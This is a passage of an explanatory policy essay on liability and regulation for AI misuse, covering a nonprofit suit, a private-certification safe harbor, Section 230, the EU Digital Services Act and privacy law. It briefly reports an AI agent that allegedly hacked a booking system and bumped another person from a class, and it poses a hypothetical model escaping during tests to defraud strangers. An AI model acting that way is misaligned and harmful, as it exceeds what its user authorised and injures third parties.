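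In the broadest suit, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five such practices, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. When that article appeared on November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

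Most of the incidents in the complaint are break-ins that nobody requested, though it also says the models could enable cyberattacks and bioweapons. The nonprofits will need to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, as California requires of private plaintiffs under this statute. If they do, they will be asking one state judge to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate. The judge could find some practices unfair and still order something much smaller, such as outside testing. The statute doesn't provide for damages, so victims would get none either way.

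Much of the complaint consists of warnings by the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". This is awkward for anyone who wants developers to be frank about danger, because other executives will say less about it if the suit succeeds.

### The private-certification proposal

Ball's 2025 proposal would replace lawsuits over misuse with a more predictable system. A legislature would set up a commission to license private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. A developer could choose a certifier, meet its published safety and security standards, and submit to an audit every year. In return, the developer would get a safe harbor from tort suits over harm from customers' misuse of its models.

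The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards, and the commission could take away the license of a certifier that ignored such breaches. Developers could still be sued under statutes such as consumer-protection laws, so the safe harbor would do little to stop the suits by Florida and the four nonprofits. A developer would also remain liable for harm from its own use of its models.

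To win, the contractor would now have to show worse conduct than a failure to read a flag, such as managers knowing that nobody was reading the flags and doing nothing about it.

Ball's main argument for the shield is that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. If a fraudster phones thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He adds that nearly anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable, so a rule based on foreseeable harm could make developers liable for almost everything. He fears that a single bad ruling from a judge and jury with no AI expertise could set the American industry back by months.

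The comparison with the telephone is only partly useful, because a chatbot writes the fraudster's words instead of just carrying them, and the developer's software has already checked the request for signs of fraud. Ball notes that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Those industries got their protection along with binding rules, but joining his plan would be optional for developers.

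Ball doesn't think developers should escape responsibility. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day and says it would be "fundamentally unjust" to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with them. Certification is supposed to make developers prevent those frauds, so the proposal depends on how demanding the certifiers are.

### What the developer, the certifier and the government would want

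A developer will join the safe harbor if certification costs less than the lawsuits it avoids. The earlier monitoring example illustrates the possible effect, assuming that misuse costs the company money only through lawsuits. Without a safe harbor, the company chooses strong monitoring only if it expects to pay for more than 57% of the harm. With one, it spends $30 million on strong monitoring and pays nothing for the harm that remains, so joining makes sense if it would otherwise expect to pay for more than 40%. Between 40% and 57%, the company therefore adopts strong monitoring only if there is a safe harbor.

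A company below 40% stays out. Since courts have not yet made developers pay for customers' crimes, many developers may reasonably expect to be well below that. Ball's plan therefore works best if plaintiffs first win a few large cases. He hopes that a certificate will also attract business customers, which could persuade some developers to join anyway.

A certifier needs developers to choose it, and Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, methods and technical standards. Competition should discourage pointless paperwork, but it also rewards a certifier that requires less of developers.

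Suppose one certifier accepts basic monitoring. A company that expected to pay for 70% of the harm would have chosen strong monitoring, at a total cost of $40.5 million. It can now join that certifier, drop to basic monitoring and pay $10 million plus fees. The harm from misuse rises from $15 million a year to $50 million, and the victims can't sue.

Ball anticipated this in his proposal. If the commission revokes a certifier's license, every company that used that certifier loses its protection, including companies that did nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax, because a disaster at another client could leave them unprotected too. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument" and intends the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

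Revoking a certifier's license may be too blunt a penalty to use. If three of the largest developers shared a certifier, revocation would expose all three to suits, and officials who worry about competition with China would look hard for a reason to delay. A developer also can't easily see how its certifier treats a rival. The proposal doesn't specify whether revocation would apply to harm that had already happened. If it doesn't, the people hurt in the disaster that exposed the certifier would still have nobody to sue.

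The commission would need milder penalties, such as fining a certifier or suspending its right to take new clients. It would also need its own evidence, such as results from conversations planted by government testers, to spot a lax certifier before a disaster. Ball's plan lets the commission investigate but gives it no broad power to make rules, because he wants to limit political interference, which is a sensible concern after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

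Congress has considered related ideas. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a Republican bill that would have shielded developers from liability if they published information about their models, which is much easier than passing an audit. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the July 2026 version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have had the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies.

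### Who pays the victim

Ball responds to the charge that victims would go unpaid by arguing that they already do badly under tort law. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, and by the estimates he cites, only about half the money awarded reaches victims, while much of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. He contrasts this with the federal program for people injured by vaccines, where an estimated 85% reaches victims.

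That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his proposal doesn't include one. A certified developer would pay its certifier, and the victim would get nothing from either.

How much a victim gives up under the shield depends on the size of the harm. The contractor gives up very little, because suing a large AI company would cost him far more than $40,000. A family whose child is killed, or a hospital that hackers shut down for a month, might give up a case worth millions. Ball offers a variant that would solve part of this problem. The full shield would cover only harm below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above the limit, a court could presume that the developer had been careful and let victims prove otherwise, or the protection could end. The family still could not sue the developer if its child were the only victim.

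Gun makers already have a similar shield. Since 2005, federal law has blocked most suits against them over crimes committed with their products, without requiring any certification in return, though some claims fall under its exceptions. In 2022, families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School settled with the insurers of the gun maker Remington for $73 million, after arguing that its marketing had broken a state consumer law. The wording of a shield's exceptions can therefore matter as much as the shield itself. For AI developers, lawyers would spend years litigating what "grossly negligent" means for a chatbot.

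### The SAFE AI Act's liability clause

The SAFE AI Act, a bill that two Democrats and a Republican are drafting in the House of Representatives, deals with the other kind of harm. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release. Besides liability, which can compensate the person harmed, the bill would punish companies for violations with civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

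A case in Australia shows what the clause is for. Axios reports that a user asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The user hadn't asked for a hack, so he seems like the wrong person to blame. The developer trained the agent and is better placed to stop it from breaking into other systems.

| | Ordinary tort law | Ball's plan, if the developer is certified | SAFE AI Act draft |
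|---|---|---|---|
| Ray has a chatbot write a fraudulent letter | Developer might pay if careless, but the claim is weak | Developer is shielded unless reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | Probably not covered |
| An agent hacks a booking system that its user only wanted to use | Developer might pay if careless | No shield, because the user did not misuse it | Developer is liable |
| A model escapes during the developer's own tests and defrauds strangers | Developer probably pays | No shield | Developer is liable |

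Congress could pass both without much conflict, since Ball also wants developers to answer for a model that escapes and defrauds people. The hard cases are in between. If the user had told the agent to get him into the class "whatever it takes", the developer would say he had asked for the hack, and the user would say he only meant it to keep refreshing the page. A developer with a safe harbor for misuse would have a strong reason to blame every accident on a user. Someone would have to read the conversation to decide who was responsible, and the developer holds the only copy.

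Other proposals in Congress also favor plaintiffs. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws. A statutory duty of care would remove one of the contractor's difficulties if it covered strangers like him and let him sue. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026), who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that such a duty needn't crush startups, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on a company's resources. But Nonnecke is writing about protecting children who use chatbots, so the argument doesn't settle what a developer should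 owe a stranger whom its customer defrauds.

### What insurers do

A company with liability insurance passes part of its risk to an insurer, which then has its own reason to prevent harm. The insurer can demand an audit, charge less for better monitoring or refuse to sell a policy. Unlike Ball's certifier, it loses money when it accepts weak controls. But if it can't tell good monitoring from bad, it will charge careful and careless developers much the same, and a developer whose losses are covered has less reason to be careful.

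Insurers also leave markets when they can't price the risk. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns unable to afford insurance, or to buy it at all. Something similar may be starting with AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A deployer whose insurer adopts one could have no cover for a lawsuit over its chatbot unless it buys a special policy.

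There may not be enough insurance to cover the largest disasters. The nonprofits' complaint cites a November filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is plausible, even though companies list every risk they can think of in such filings. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* uses nuclear power as a model. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute to a pool that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at about that amount. AI developers could share the cost of a catastrophe in the same way, although each would then be paying for its rivals' mistakes and would want a say in how those rivals monitor their users.

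None of this would help with an invoice fraud, but the contractor could have insured himself. Many insurers sell businesses cover for payments that an impostor tricks them into making, usually with a fairly low limit. Such a policy may pay only if the business confirmed the new bank details by phoning a number it already had, and that call would have kept Ray from getting any money.

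## How the work was divided for social media and privacy

The contractor could at least get a court to examine what the developer of Ray's chatbot did. If Ray had posted the false bank details on Facebook instead, a suit against Facebook would probably have ended much sooner, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for their users' posts. The law left the policing of American social media mostly to the platforms. Companies that collect personal data have no similar protection, but Congress has never passed a general privacy law.

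### What Section 230 did

Congress wanted Section 230 because of two court rulings. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material it had carried without reviewing. In 1995 a New York court held that a rival service, Prodigy, could be liable for a defamatory post because it screened what users wrote. An online service was therefore safest from liability if it moderated nothing.

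Section 230 removed that penalty. Courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. They also may not hold it liable for removing material it considers objectionable, if it acts in good faith. Reason explains that if someone defames another person on Facebook, the writer of the post is responsible and Meta is not. This protection doesn't cover federal crimes, copyright or, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims.

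Courts therefore don't hold a platform liable for moderating, or usually for failing to moderate. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend put fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and, by Herrick's account, sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick said Grindr had ignored about 100 complaints. He sued, arguing that the app was defective because it had no good way to keep an abusive user out. A federal court dismissed his main claims because of Section 230, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019.

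In the earlier monitoring example, a company chose weak monitoring because it bore only part of the harm. Section 230 makes that part smaller by removing most lawsuits, so the company's remaining concerns are bad publicity, lost users and nervous advertisers. Copyright shows the difference a legal duty can make. Under a 1998 law, a platform keeps its protection from copyright liability only if it takes down infringing files when the owners complain. YouTube went further and built a system that checks new videos against the owners' files.

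Section 230 is valuable to companies largely because it can end a case early. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt, argue that without early dismissal many websites would delete lawful posts to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. They strongly criticize the Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Meta and TikTok had tried to appeal, before trial, rulings that let claims over addictive products go ahead. The court dismissed the appeals because Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026).

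A trial judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start. But a company that loses that argument in the western states, where most large AI developers are based, will now usually have to wait until the case ends to appeal. More than 3,000 suits against social media companies can continue.

Many of these suits challenge the design of the apps rather than particular posts. That approach has already led to a verdict in Los Angeles against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms.

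### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a developer from suits over what its chatbot writes, but early signs suggest it may not. The law protects a service only from liability for information from another "content provider", a term that includes anyone even partly responsible for creating the information. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its developer may fit that definition. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument that Section 230 would not protect chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, but his remark was not a ruling.

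Some companies don't seem to expect much protection from Section 230. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) pointed out that Character.AI had raised several defenses in a suit over its chatbot, but not Section 230. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over its Bard chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault against him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation law at this stage.

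The clearest rulings on Section 230 and generative AI concern platforms that added AI tools to an existing service. The law firm Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which a federal court in California decided that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two other cases, the same court distinguished between publishing an advertisement and using AI to improve it. It treated whether Meta's tools had contributed enough for Meta to lose protection as a question of fact, which usually means the case must continue. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that in the more recent case, *Bouck v. Meta*, the court had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and that its ruling doesn't bind other courts.

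Ray's developer would have a better Section 230 argument than Google has against Starbuck. Ray chose the lie, supplied the account number and sent the letter, so the developer could argue that the information came from him. But the chatbot wrote the persuasive parts, and two parties can be responsible for the same text. If the contractor instead claimed that the developer failed to close Ray's account, his case would look more like Herrick's, which lost.

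A developer can also win without Section 230. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit that blamed Twitter for an Islamic State attack because the group had used its service. The Court didn't rely on Section 230. It saw Twitter's recommendation software as a passive tool that treated all content alike, and found that communications companies have no general duty to cut off customers who use their services for crime. A chatbot that helps plan an attack is less passive. But developers will certainly cite the case, and they could still do so if Congress passed the bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230.

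### How the platforms policed themselves

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Two weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *The Washington Post* that governments needed to take a more active role and that he agreed with lawmakers who thought Facebook had too much power over speech. He proposed that independent bodies set standards for harmful content and measure companies against them. In 2021 he told Congress that large platforms should keep Section 230's protection only if they could show they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content.

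That idea resembles Ball's plan for certifying AI developers and raises the same suspicion, because Facebook already had expensive moderation systems and many of its smaller competitors did not. Congress didn't adopt the idea, so no one knows whether the standards would have been demanding.

Facebook created its own outside reviewer, the Oversight Board. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, write that the company wanted out of the "hotseat" after it admitted that people had used its service to incite violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and to interfere in elections. Both are members of the board, which is a reason to discount their praise for it somewhat. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

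Meta's Oversight Board received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions between October 2020, when it started taking cases, and the end of 2021. With so few decisions, it can clarify a rule but can't correct most mistakes. It also has little control over Meta's larger decisions. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on immigration and gender. The board later criticized Meta for making the changes hastily, without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights.

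A similar board could help some people whom AI companies wrongly ban, and the reasons it published would show how developers interpret their rules. Carozza and Nossel call those rules "paper-thin", comparing OpenAI's guidelines of about 1,000 words with Meta's roughly 80 pages of community standards. But a board that hears users' complaints would not help the contractor, who never had an account.

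The platforms had more success sharing fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a joint database in 2016 and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism the next year. When one member adds a file's fingerprint, the others can find copies on their own services, but each decides for itself whether to remove them.

Matching copies of a video limits its spread only as well as the least careful service allows. In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch attack, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video, blocking 1.2 million during upload and removing about 300,000 after they had appeared on the site. In 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut off a gunman's broadcast of a racist shooting in Buffalo, New York, within two minutes, but a copy on a smaller site, Streamable, received more than three million views.

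AI developers could share fingerprints of generated abuse images or the text of known jailbreaks in the same way. This wouldn't work for Ray's letter, because he can have a chatbot rewrite it so that no two versions match. To stop him, companies would have to share information about Ray himself, such as his payment details, and have rules for correcting the record if they were wrong about him.

### What the Digital Services Act changed

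The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, kept platforms' protection from liability. A platform isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it finds out and fails to act quickly. The DSA also bars governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor users.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how companies run their moderation, requiring them to explain removals and let users challenge them. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess every year the risks they create, reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give data to approved researchers. The European Commission can fine these services up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

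One article of the DSA is directly relevant to Tumbler Ridge. It requires a company that hosts users' content to tell the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Unlike the American emergency rule, it is mandatory. The danger doesn't have to be imminent, and the article covers crimes that are only likely to happen. It is unclear whether the article applies to private conversations with a chatbot, because the drafters were thinking of services that store what users upload.

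The Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening its investigation. It considered X's paid blue check marks deceptive and also objected to the company's poor advertising archive and obstruction of researchers. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. X is still challenging the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

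The next two fines, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress, went to Chinese shopping sites that had failed to deal with illegal goods. The AliExpress case is the best example so far of a regulator examining whether a company's controls work. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission found the company had not checked whether it had enough staff to review suspect listings. The company judged its moderation by a single flattering metric, while its own tests found dangerous products still on sale weeks after being flagged. It also had a policy for punishing bad sellers but didn't enforce it.

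A regulator could ask the same questions about Ray's developer without reading every user's conversations: how many reviewers the company employs, how long flags wait for review, and whether banned users come back. The remedy could also be similar. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu must use "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures reduce the risk, and has four months to produce an interim assessment.

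Enforcement against social networks has been slower. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the design of Facebook and Instagram encourages addictive use (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). In November it told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

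On December 3, the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little to stop fraudulent ads from reaching people on its platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). It said that millions of these ads had received billions of views in the EU. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still respond. But it shows that a law about risk can cover ordinary fraud, which the American frontier AI laws and the EU's code for AI models leave out.

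### How far the European rules reach AI

X's chatbot Grok became a test case because it combines generative AI with a social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and the results spread on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a campaign group's estimate of at least 23,000 sexualized images of children. She argues that the Act's duty to assess risks should have helped prevent this, and asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. The European Commission is investigating, and a separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in December 2026.

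On August 31, 2026, the Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function had a reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. They add that most people don't mainly use ChatGPT to search the web, and that the status of its ordinary chat function is unsettled. OpenAI might have to assess that function as a "related system".

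This matters for Ray because his request for a letter needs no search. If the Commission counts chat as a related system, OpenAI will have to assess the risk of fraud in chat and have an auditor check the result. Otherwise the DSA will cover ChatGPT's web searches but not the false invoices it writes.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a similar gap. It requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including fraud. Ofcom, the regulator, writes codes of practice, and a company that follows the relevant code counts as complying. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and ask a court to block a service.

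Ofcom's early fines were much smaller than that. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, and in December it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million for weak age checks. 4chan refused to pay and challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court. A regulator can do little to a foreign company with no staff or money in the country except block it, and the same will be true of small AI developers.

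In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the Grok images. But it explained that the Act didn't cover a chatbot that talked to a single user, didn't search the web and produced no pornography. The next month, the British government said it would close the gap.

### When officials lean on a company

Officials can also influence a platform without passing a law. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, without deciding when such pressure becomes unconstitutional. It found they hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts or were likely to cause more.

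A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court had held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. So users have a right against such pressure but will rarely be able to prove it happened. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because users may never notice that it has become vague about a political subject, whereas they can see that a post has disappeared. Congress could make government pressure easier to detect by requiring agencies to publish their requests to developers, with a delay for active investigations.

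*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) was about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate users' posts, with the aim of making them remove less. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law and another upheld the Texas law. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for a fuller analysis, but the majority explained that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed and how to order them.

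It is an open question whether this also protects a chatbot's refusals. Crowell notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether an algorithm still carries out a human editorial choice when AI decides what counts as "hateful". If refusals are the developer's speech, a state could not require a chatbot to discuss lawful subjects that its developer wants to avoid. The state could still punish help with a crime, because the First Amendment doesn't protect a fraudster's letter or instructions meant to help somebody commit murder.

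Even disclosure rules can conflict with the First Amendment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law that required AI developers to disclose numbers, such as how many users they reported to the police, would probably be less open to a First Amendment challenge than one that required them to define extremism.

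### Privacy by notice and consent

American privacy law has traditionally relied on notice and consent. A company publishes a policy describing what it does with personal data, and people who use the service count as having agreed to it. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. Few people read these policies, so their consent puts little pressure on companies.

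The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce a company's written policy by treating a broken promise as deception. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, but it can obtain an order, often through a settlement, and seek penalties if the company violates the order.

Facebook went through both stages. In 2011 it settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly made it public. The settlement required an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments, and in its report for the two years to February 2017 it concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance.

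In December 2015, in the middle of that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data through a personality quiz. The full scale, up to 87 million people, became public only in 2018, when a whistleblower went to the press. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, attributes part of the failure to the fact that the order required an assessment, which is less demanding than an audit, and that assessors could rely heavily on what Facebook's managers told them.

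In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2011 order. That was the largest privacy penalty any company had paid, but it was only about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too weak to change how the company made money.

The new order also required better checks. The assessor must gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on managers, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company complies. The 2026 White House accord on AI has a similar structure, but under it no public authority can remove an auditor.

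The new assessments seem to have found more problems. In May 2023 the FTC said the independent assessor had identified significant gaps in Facebook's privacy program. The agency proposed barring Meta from making money from minors' data. Meta disputed the findings and sued to block the proceeding. A good assessor can show a regulator that a company is falling short, but the regulator may still need years to make the company improve.

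### Europe's privacy law and the American states

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, depends less on consent. A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, should collect no more than it needs for a stated purpose, and must let people see their data and, in many cases, delete it on request. Regulators can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide revenue. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

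Privacy regulators were also among the first to act against a chatbot. On March 31, 2023, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The dispute was about data and children rather than misuse, but it shows how quickly a company can change its product when a regulator can block it.

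The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have passed their own. California's took effect in 2020. State attorneys general enforce nearly all of these laws, and California lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

A 2008 Illinois law on fingerprints, face scans and similar data lets people sue companies that violate their rights under it for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that recognized faces in users' photographs, and said in 2021 that it would shut the system down. Texas passed a similar law in 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Texas collected $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024, more than twice the Illinois settlement, but it did not sue until 2022. The Illinois users, who didn't need an official to sue for them, had already won their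 settlement by then.

### How the federal privacy bills failed

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, as businesses wanted, and, after a two-year delay, let individuals sue companies, as many Democrats wanted. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2.

Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic House speaker, objected that the bill didn't guarantee the same protection as the law in her home state, California, and it never got a vote in the full House. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

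In 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have given individuals a stronger right to sue. House Republican leaders opposed it. A revised draft dropped its civil rights protections, so civil rights groups turned against it too. The House committee canceled its vote in June, minutes before the meeting.

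Republicans wouldn't support a federal privacy law with a stronger right to sue, and Senator Cantwell wouldn't support one with a weaker right. California opposed overriding state laws, but businesses had little reason to support a federal law that didn't override them. Delay makes agreement harder, because each new state law gives more members of Congress a law from their own state to protect. Congress is now divided over AI legislation on the same two issues, the right to sue and whether federal law should override state laws.

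### What is different about AI

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two technologies feature by feature. Both determine what content people see, both use algorithms that outsiders can't easily inspect, and both have been accused of political bias. But a chatbot converses with the user instead of connecting them to other people. It also moderates content before the user sees it, while a social network usually moderates after somebody has posted.

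Appel concludes that, for regulation, these are mostly "differences in degree, and not differences in kind." That is reasonable for political bias, one of the paper's main concerns, but less convincing for misuse, where it matters a great deal whether outsiders can see the content and whether the company helped write it.

| | Social media | Personal data | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the harm | The platform, other users, journalists and researchers | Often only the company, until a leak | The developer sees the request and the victim sees the result |
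| Who makes the content | Mostly users | People, and companies that record their behavior | The user and the model together |
| Whether it is public | Often | No | Usually not, unless the user publishes it |
| Who is immune from suit in the US | Platforms, for most claims over users' posts | Nobody in general, but few laws let individuals sue | Probably nobody, though courts haven't settled it |
| Who checks the company | In the US, mostly itself; in Europe, auditors and regulators | The FTC and states in the US; data regulators in Europe | Mostly itself and auditors it chooses; in the EU, also the Commission for the most capable models |

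Because so much of social media is public, outsiders could find harm that the companies had missed or kept quiet about. The campaigners could count Grok's images because Grok posted them on X. They could not have counted images it produced in private chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the DSA to help researchers study ChatGPT, for example how it chooses its sources, but it gives researchers without special approval a right only to data that is already public. Research access is therefore likely to reveal less about AI misuse than it did about social media.

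Testing should work better for chatbots than for social media. To find out whether Facebook catches scams, an inspector has to post one where real people might see it. With a chatbot, an inspector can ask for a fraudulent letter in private, see whether the chatbot refuses, and delete any letter it writes.

Companies can also withdraw access that depends on their goodwill, as social media companies have done. X ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook. Carozza and Nossel recall that Elon Musk promised a content moderation council when he bought Twitter, then dissolved the company's existing advisory council two months later. METR's access to Anthropic is much deeper than those researchers had, but it too depends on the company. By contrast, the DSA's rules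 on data access for researchers gave the Commission a legal basis to fine X.

A company's source of revenue affects how much misuse it will tolerate. In November 2025, Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold. Meta called the revenue estimate rough and too inclusive.

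A developer has less reason to be so patient with Ray, because his subscription is worth very little to it. Appel notes that AI companies have so far favored subscriptions, while social networks rely on advertising. That difference is shrinking, since OpenAI has begun selling ads in ChatGPT. A regulator should therefore ask whether advertisers get more chances than users do.

Privacy law also gives a reason to be careful with small companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Some of those apps may have been no loss, because they made money by misusing data. But the result supports reserving the most expensive duties for large services, as the DSA does.

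Notice and consent is the part of privacy law least suited to addressing misuse. Ray agreed to a usage policy when he signed up, then ignored it. No policy wording would have helped the contractor, who never agreed to anything.

Legal immunity is also hard to withdraw once an industry depends on it. Congress passed Section 230 before Google or Facebook existed. In 30 years it has made only one major exception, for sex trafficking. If lawmakers give AI developers a safe harbor, they could make it expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Developers would then have to show what the public had received in return for the immunity.

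## Why the United States has been slow to act

Congress held its first prominent hearings on modern AI in May 2023. As of December 2026, no federal law required developers to look for misuse, and the only misuse they had to report was child sexual abuse. A dispute over state laws helped defeat the federal privacy bills and has since delayed AI bills. But Congress didn't start fighting over state AI laws until 2025, so that dispute can't explain the first two years of delay.

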